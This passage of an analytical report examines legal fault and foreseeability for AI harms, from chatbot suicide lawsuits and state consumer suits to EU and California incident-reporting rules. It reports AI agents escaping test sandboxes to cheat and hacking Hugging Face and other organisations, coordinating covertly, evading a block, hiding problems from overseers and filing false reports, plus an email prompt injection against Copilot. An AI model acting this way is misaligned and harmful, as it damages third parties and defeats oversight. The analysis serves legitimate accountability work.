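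Garcia had made a similar claim under a Florida statute that prohibits intentionally simulating sexual activity online in front of a child. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether the statute covered the conversations. Her ruling is therefore little help in predicting whether a chatbot's output can violate a statute about what a person does deliberately.

The proceeding has continued to grow. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected more cases, and asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. In October 2026 lawyers filed four more in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (1 December 2026), that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character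 was bound to suffer. At the time, the families were still trying to establish whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

In April 2026, a federal judge let a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve the whole dispute. The ruling concerned the overlap between the two lawsuits and has no bearing on whether OpenAI was at fault.

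### The states' claims about safety statements

State governments have taken a different approach, which may let them win without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew. Florida sued the company in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

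A basic consumer-protection claim concerns whether what a company told the public was misleading. In Garcia's case, Conway listed the elements of such a claim under Florida law as a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. None of these is a state of mind, so Garcia did not have to allege that anyone had meant to deceive Sewell. Her claim survived because she had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them.

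Suppose the developer of the hospital's triage model had advertised it as reliable for patients of every age. If the model often missed heart attacks in patients over 80, the advertisement was misleading whether the developer had hidden a failed test, skipped the test, or tested carefully and missed the problem by bad luck. A state could prove its case with the advertisement and the model's error rate, but the patients' families would need the developer's files to prove recklessness.

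Some statements about safety are harder to test. OpenAI could argue that a general promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false. The states also challenge the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which are more specific. They cite OpenAI's broken pledge to give safety research a larger share of computing power too, but a company can make a promise sincerely and then fail to keep it. To show that this one was deceptive, the states would probably need evidence of what OpenAI intended when it made the pledge, which is again hard to prove.

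Some states also require more proof for certain claims or for higher penalties, and federal courts require extra detail when a consumer claim amounts to an accusation of fraud. Under that rule, Garcia had to identify the misleading statements, who made them and how they misled her son, Sewell. She did this for the characters that claimed to be real, but never alleged that Sewell believed the "therapist" characters held real licences.

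A victory for the states would therefore show that OpenAI had misled people about safety, but not necessarily that it had known the truth. The states also cite whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers and did too little testing between releases. If a document proved that an executive had read a bad test result before approving a safety claim, it could also help the families in San Francisco obtain punitive damages.

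The states coordinated the eight lawsuits they filed on one day. They share the same lawyers, and large passages of the suits are identical. Until the states produce evidence of their own, an investigator should give the suits little more weight than a single complaint, rather than count them as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

Many of the accusations repeat ones that states made against Meta over social media, including that it designed its products to keep children using them. Meta settled with states in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest this may have encouraged the suits against OpenAI. The settlement gives OpenAI reason to take the claims seriously, but it cannot show what OpenAI's executives knew about GPT-4o.

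## Harm by AI agents acting on their own

OpenAI could hardly claim that conversations like Adam Raine's were unforeseeable, because it had written rules for them. A developer can more believably claim not to have foreseen a harm caused by an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself, such as running code, logging in to websites or spending money. One of those actions can harm a stranger whom neither the user nor the developer had in mind.

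In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of such cases. In many of them, the company was still training or testing the model, so it was both developer and deployer and could not attribute the failure to a customer. The agents still caused real harm because they reached other organisations' working systems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent from affecting the outside world. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI did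 not connect its models to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI called its model's hacking of a startup an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* argues that it was expected. Both can be right, because whether the harm was expected depends on how precisely one describes it.

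| Description of the harm | Evidence from before the intrusion began on 11 July | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face through flaws nobody knew about | None published | Probably not |
| Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw this happen in late May | Yes |
| An AI agent disobeys its instructions | A warning from a United Nations scientific panel | Yes, but this is true of every agent |

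Rudaw quoted the panel's preliminary report as warning that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". According to a United Nations transcript, the report was presented in the week before 6 July. The warning was public in time, but it is too general to show that OpenAI was careless, because it included no precaution that OpenAI had skipped.

The middle description is the fairest, because a precaution against escapes would have protected Hugging Face and any other company the agents might have attacked. OpenAI already had such a precaution, software that monitors an agent's *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it has since used what it learned from the incident to improve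 its monitors, so the July version might have caught less.

OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it uses for customers. In a later test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI left the safeguards off to find out what the models could do without them. That purpose explains the missing restrictions better than the missing monitors, because monitoring an agent need not change its score.

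### What OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests

The agents had been leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service since 12 May. They overloaded it on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The security team closed one known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages and had regained internet access.

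An investigator should examine the decision to restart most closely. OpenAI had information about the risk, because a team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, knowledge was split between people, as it was among GM's engineers, and the restart was probably negligent but not a knowing deployment.

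OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". That is close to an admission of constructive knowledge. To find recklessness, an investigator would need evidence that someone who understood what had happened in May approved the restart or declined to stop it. The best place to look would be the messages the May team sent and any replies.

Outsiders have so far had to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account of who knew what. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own report on the models' behaviour. But the Institute for Security and Technology had noted beforehand that METR's review would cover a specific set of questions and would not be a full investigation of the causes.

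OpenAI may also have had another warning. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion, it described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. If that escape came before the restart, the restart is harder to defend, but the date of the announcement does not show when the escape happened.

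### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, before any of the events at OpenAI that might have served as a warning.

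Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, and neither company noticed. Claude could therefore reach the internet without escaping the test environment, and it found real targets while looking for its fictional one. In the most serious incident, it extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

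Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment in the model. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it weakens any argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Checking whether a test computer was connected to the internet did not require predicting how an AI would reason. Anthropic acknowledges that such a check, or live monitoring of the tests, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A finding of negligence looks fairly easy to support on these facts. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests recklessness, because nobody there knew the connection was open.

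The models' reasoning complicates that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real system, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that one planned step would be a real attack if the model was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Nobody at Anthropic had read this reasoning, so it is no better evidence of actual knowledge than the automatic flags on Adam Raine's messages. But it does show that Anthropic held the information in April, and that a more thorough review might have found it three months earlier.

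### How one disclosure changes the next case

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found suspicious runs on the first day, stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review shows that the precaution took little effort once someone had thought of it, and it sets a standard for other developers. A company that ran similar tests in September 2026 without checking whether they could reach the internet would find it very hard to call an escape unforeseeable, even if its own tests had never gone wrong.

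A disclosure gives notice only of the kind of failure it describes. After the Hugging Face case, developers have notice that agents can escape from tests, but the case would be weak evidence against a shop whose agent gave a customer the wrong refund. Later evidence can make the notice more precise. Anthropic put two newer models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and they took harmful actions substantially less often, though still "at concerning rates". In every case the models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Still, Anthropic now has a result, with a date, from its own testing for a specific danger. If it later ran these models with an open connection and no monitoring, that result would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than anything from April.

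OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. It released six of them on 17 September, along with a framework for such reports (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the six, a model in training left notes telling its later runs to mention problems only if asked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

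An investigator can't count all 19 cases as ignored warnings without knowing when each one happened and when someone at the company found out.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from sandboxes | From late May | Late May, by one team | Notice before the July restart |
| An OpenAI agent pays for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | 26 June | September | Notice from September, but not in July |
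| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | 23 and 24 July | Notice from late July |
| An OpenAI model that grades other models tries to upload false reports | 6 October | By mid-October | The problem continued after OpenAI announced stricter controls in August |

The discovery date matters just as much when investigators judge a delay in telling the victims. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI found the breach in September and reported it within days, it failed to monitor its agent adequately. If somebody at OpenAI knew in June, the company withheld the information for about three months, which is much worse and closer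 to what Cruise did.

One of the cases OpenAI published in October also happened in June and involved a government website. An agent got around a block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, while its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI did not name the website, so an investigator shouldn't assume that it was the Medicare portal, or count the two reports as separate warnings, without checking.

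By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). After those notifications, OpenAI can no longer call it unprecedented when agents enter systems without permission. The European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

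Businesses that deploy agents have also been warned. OpenAI tells customers in its guide *Misalignment monitoring* that monitoring can miss problems, and advises them to have a person approve consequential actions. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that "we should not be surprised" when an agent that has been given only a goal oversteps its intended scope.

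Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing risks. That concern applies here too, because OpenAI's framework is voluntary and no industry standard exists. Courts can partly correct this by holding that every developer of similar agents should have known about a published case, including developers that publish nothing.

### Bad instructions, excessive permissions and unexpected actions

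Knowing that a kind of failure was foreseeable does not establish who should have prevented it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a method for finding out why an agent did something harmful. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sort causes into three types:

- *System factors* are features that stay the same wherever people use the agent, such as its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
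- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. They include the task, the tools the agent can use and the information it encounters.
- *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes its behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

Investigators need different records for each type. Training documents and logs of changes to the system are relevant to system factors. User prompts, the web pages an agent read, and details of its tools are relevant to contextual factors. The agent's written reasoning and its actions are relevant to all three types, and are the main evidence of cognitive errors.

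Suppose the agent in Abungu's surgery-list example moved the cardiac patient down the list so that two shorter operations could fill an earlier gap, and the patient died while waiting.

| Possible explanation | Type of factor | Records that would show it | Whose care to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager told the agent to maximise the number of operations and did not mention urgency | Contextual (the task) | The prompt | The hospital's |
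| The agent only had to suggest changes, but it could make them without approval | Contextual (the tools) | The tool's permissions and how the agent obtained them | The hospital's, or the developer's if this was the default |
| The agent had clear instructions never to move urgent patients, and moved one | Cognitive error, perhaps arising from a system factor | Its reasoning and actions, training records, a reconstruction with the same version | The developer's |

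The framework puts a bad instruction and an excessive permission in the same category, so an investigator has to look one level below that category to tell them apart. Several explanations are often true at once. For example, Anthropic gave Claude false information about its environment and no limits on where to look, so the task was flawed. The open connection was an excessive permission. Opus 4.7 then continued after recognising a real target, although no instruction told it to.

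Part of the cause at OpenAI was the task. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. This is a system factor, and it means the important decisions were made before July. An investigator would ask who was reviewing the training runs and whether anyone had noticed the increase.

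An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), lists the system's malfunction as a direct cause of the intrusion. Under the framework, the malfunction is only the last of several causes, and it follows decisions that people made about the reward, the impossible tasks, the missing monitors and the restart.

The framework was designed for finding causes and does not cover what anyone knew. An "unexpected action" is one that the instructions did not call for, but it may still have been foreseeable. To grade fault, an investigator also has to establish when people knew about a problem, for instance by checking whether the hospital had seen its agent ignore an instruction before.

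Investigators may also be unable to determine the cause from the records. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken commands hidden in the email for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft's logs might show which. But a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, and a developer may have deleted the logs before investigators request them.

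### California's ban on the autonomy defence

In California, civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law only stops defendants from arguing that they owe nothing because the agent made its own decision. They can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and raise any other defence. The plaintiff still has to prove a case. If the surgery patient's family sues in California, the developer can argue that it tested the agent on 10,000 surgery lists, that the agent never moved an urgent patient, and that no reasonable developer would have expected it to.

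Both arguments rely on the fact that the agent chose the step itself. Judges will have to decide whether a defendant is using that fact as evidence about foreseeability or as the forbidden excuse. A useful check is whether the argument would make sense for a machine with no autonomy. For example, a lift manufacturer could argue that its tests revealed no defect, but it could not blame an accident on the lift's own choice.

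Causation also remains open. Suppose the hospital carelessly failed to monitor its agent, and the patient died within a minute of the agent moving them. The hospital could argue that monitoring would not have saved the patient.

AB 316 therefore does little for a plaintiff whose injury was unforeseeable. Abungu's proposal to presume foreseeability at the duty stage would help such a plaintiff more. AB 316 mainly stops companies from blaming the AI, though jurors may still see it as the culprit.

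### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, for a total of 398 judgments. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data.

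Participants in the experiment first divided the fault, as percentages, among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company behind the AI separately.

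Where that blame went next depends on what counts as a shift. Three participants happened to give the same first answer in the manuscript case, and one of them then changed their mind sharply.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes on all the AI's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
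| One participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the deployer should take on all the AI's fault, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, only larger increases count as a shift, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). These are percentages of judgments, not of the AI's fault that victims and users took on.

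The lower figure is better evidence that people turned against the victim or user. The higher figure depends on assuming that the deployer bears all of the AI's fault, a moral position the experiment could not test. But even a proportional increase costs a victim money. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, someone with a $100,000 injury would receive $90,000 at 10% fault, $88,000 at 12% and $75,000 at 25%.

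Learning how fault affects compensation rarely changed the result. Some states deny a victim any compensation, or make one defendant liable for the whole sum, above a certain share of fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned other rules. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user, but note that this would not help when the blame shifts to the victim.

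The experiment is weak evidence about real trials. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, read short descriptions, and decided alone. The first question listed the AI as a possible culprit, which may have prompted some people to blame it. Everyone who blamed the AI then had to answer again without that option, so there was no comparison group to show how much their answers would have changed anyway. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm, so moving blame to the user may have been correct in those cases. All four cases concerned unintentional harm, and none separated the developer from the deployer, so the results cannot show how jurors would treat a company that had ignored a warning.

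Still, the experiment reveals a problem that would not show up in a real verdict. Real jurors enter their percentages of fault on a form that doesn't list the AI. If they find the surgery patient's hospital 60% at fault and the developer 40%, nobody can tell how much of either figure began as blame for the agent. An investigator using such a verdict should look for the specific precaution each organisation failed to take and give the percentages much less weight.

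## How regulators and public inquiries find fault

A regulator usually has to explain its decision in writing, unlike a jury, which assigns percentages of fault without giving reasons. What the regulator must explain depends on the statute it enforces. Some statutes let it act whatever the company knew, some forbid a fine unless the company was at least negligent, and others treat the company's state of mind as one factor in the size of the fine. An investigator can therefore infer very little about the company's state of mind from a penalty without looking up the statute.

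### Rite Aid and the test for unfairness

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. Between 2012 and 2020, software in hundreds of Rite Aid shops compared customers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to any match. According to the FTC's complaint, thousands of these matches were false, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, a single image in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle.

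Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not depend on the company's state of mind, so the FTC could have brought the same case against Rite Aid whether or not its managers knew about the false matches.

Whether Rite Aid had taken care still mattered. The complaint alleged that it skipped precautions such as testing the software's accuracy, keeping poor photographs out of the database, training staff and counting false matches. That is very close to a negligence case, and weighing injury against benefit resembles the Hand formula. The complaint also alleged that one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The FTC did not need that clause, but it could be important evidence of notice in a suit for punitive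 damages.

The head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau called Rite Aid's use of the technology "reckless". The charge did not require recklessness, so the word had no legal effect. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. An investigator can use the case as evidence of which precautions were missing, but not of what any manager knew.

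### Fault as a condition of a fine

European data protection law is stricter about fines. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million, mainly for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A German court halted the case because the authority had not identified a person whose wrongdoing it could attribute to the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in December 2023.

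The court held that an authority can fine a company without naming a culpable individual or showing that the company's management knew of the infringement, but only if the company infringed the law "intentionally or negligently". A company meets that condition if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise that it was breaking the law.

The first point makes it much easier to find a company at fault than under California's managing-agent rule for punitive damages. The second point resembles constructive knowledge, but under *Deutsche Wohnen* the authority has to show that the company should have known it was breaking a rule, whereas an American negligence court asks whether the company should have foreseen an injury. A hospital could negligently break a record-keeping rule with no reason to expect that anyone would die. An investigator who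 copies "negligent" from a European fine into a report on a death may therefore imply that the company should have foreseen the death, which the authority did not have to show.

The EU's AI Act applies the same condition to *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build products on. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, part of an online text of the Act as amended in July 2026, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, it must find that the developer "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information, gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or withheld access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate.

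Once the Commission has proved negligence, it has little reason to also prove intent, because the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Intent could perhaps make an infringement graver, but the article does not list it separately. A decision that mentions only negligence would therefore be weak evidence that nobody inside knew what the company was doing.

### Fault as a factor in the amount

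National authorities impose fines under Article 99 of the Act, which covers most other infringements, including breaches of the rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The factors they must consider, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement", the company's size, its cooperation, any financial gain, and whether it reported the infringement itself.

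Read literally, Article 99 would let an authority fine a blameless company and fine a careless one more. But the data protection regulation in *Deutsche Wohnen* also listed whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among its factors, and the court relied partly on that wording when it made fault a condition. A company facing a fine under Article 99 would surely make the same argument. The authority could reply that lawmakers stated the condition expressly in Article 101 and left it out of Article 99. The company's argument seems slightly better, since the court was reluctant to infer liability without fault from a list of factors, but the question is open.

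### Which European duties already apply

Much of this does not yet apply to high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU published amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that they postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

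The Act's duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, has not been postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. So in practice no developer has to file an Article 73 report yet, and the lack of one in 2026 is not evidence of concealment.

The hypothetical hospital's model is among the systems affected because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If the model also counts as a medical device, Article 73 will require its developer to report only infringements of fundamental rights, even after the rules take effect. Reports of patients' deaths will go through the separate system for medical devices.

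The Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*, its developer must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, have until August 2027 to comply.

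### From harm to report

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer first determines whether a *serious incident* has happened. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The developer then considers whether its system caused the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts the system as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. In one example, which is very similar to the triage model, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

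The developer must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. Final deadlines also apply, running from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Developers of general-purpose models can follow similar deadlines in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

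| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (the code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Infringement that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

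An early report may be incomplete. Under Article 73 the developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. This rule helps investigators judge fault because it should preserve the version they need to run a test the developer skipped.

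The deadlines favour companies that monitor their systems badly, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI took nine days to connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, and the code's five-day deadline would have started only then. A report can therefore be on time even if a careful company would have caught the incident more than a week earlier.

The draft guidance also limits reporting to harm from a system's intended use or its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The developer therefore has to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable before any authority hears of the case. Suppose the developer designed the triage model for adults, but a hospital used it on children and a child died. If the developer thought this misuse was unforeseeable, it would not file a report, and the authority might never get to review that judgment.

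### California's narrower trigger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

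- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

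The definition is so narrow that it might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died or was hurt. Only the last category might fit, because the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, but someone would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

This trigger also depends partly on foreseeability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on a very large scale, and ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the exceptions. A developer that reports harm from such a risk must explain why the incident qualifies, which would make it difficult to argue later in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some company lawyers might therefore prefer a reading of the law under which no report was due.

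### What the forms leave out

Neither the EU's forms nor California's list of required contents includes a direct question about what the company knew before the harm. The EU's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection, and the date the company realised it had to report. The last field records only awareness of the incident, so it doesn't show whether the company knew about the risk beforehand.

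The final version of the report must describe possible root causes. The developer must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. This question is the most useful one on the form for judging fault, because an answer of "no longer adequate" would show that an earlier assessment existed and had missed something. The authority could then demand the earlier assessment.

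Developers who follow the code for general-purpose models have to report more, including a root-cause analysis that covers any safeguard failures. They must also report any patterns their monitoring detected that are probably connected to the incident, including near misses. If a developer had logged ten near misses of the same kind, those entries would be good evidence of notice. But this requirement concerns monitoring after release, and the code's list of what to report does not mention a failed test before release, an engineer's warning or an overruled recommendation to delay. The Commission could obtain some of this evidence by requesting records of key safety decisions under a separate part of the code, but it would have to know to ask for them.

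Companies can also describe a "root cause" in more or less detail. One might write only that its training data contained too few elderly patients, while another might add that a manager had cut the budget for collecting more data. Only the budget cut is relevant to fault, and a company writing about itself has an obvious reason to leave it out. Ezell and colleagues observed in August 2025 that the EU had not described how to carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to use.

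California requires less. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, the state's reporting mechanism covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not root causes. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a former employee could supply what the company left out.

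*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that public-records laws do not apply to the reports and that the state will publish only anonymised summaries. The first summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

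There is a fair case for leaving prior knowledge off the forms, which exist mainly to warn authorities early. A company that feared incriminating itself would report later and in vaguer terms. The EU's draft form carries a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the harm. The Commission takes a similar position on general-purpose models, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether it will hold in practice. But without prior knowledge on the form, the first official record of an incident, like the first database entry, contains almost nothing about fault, so somebody has to follow it up.

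### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has begun such a follow-up over the agents that broke into outside organisations. In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

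Drawing on a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December a decision was still pending, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Under Article 101, the Commission could fine either company for a negligently incomplete reply even if the original incident was outside the Act. Cruise likewise got into more trouble over its report of a crash than over the crash itself.

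It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were running tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach for that reason. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from "development" as well as use, and the code covers incidents throughout a model's life. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

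This uncertainty could also help the companies contest fault. If specialists disagreed about whether the Act covered these tests, a company can argue that it could not have known it was infringing the Act. The argument may fail, because EU courts have been unsympathetic to mistakes about the law in competition cases. But this kind of negligence again differs from the ordinary kind, because it depends on whether the company could have known it was breaking the law. OpenAI could win on that point even though one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in May, or lose even though nobody there had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

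### Colorado's division of fault

The European rules mostly assign each duty to a developer or a deployer in advance. Colorado takes a different approach to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues report that the state's 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, divides responsibility in these cases among developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

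Suppose a tenant-screening tool unlawfully rejects an applicant, who wins $100,000. If the court puts 30% of the fault on the tool's developer and 70% on the landlord, and each pays only its own share, the developer owes $30,000. This rule should discourage landlords and developers from trying to escape liability by blaming each other. As in the Tesla verdict, however, the percentages do not distinguish negligent from deliberate fault. The developer's 30% might reflect careless testing or a bias it knew about and concealed.

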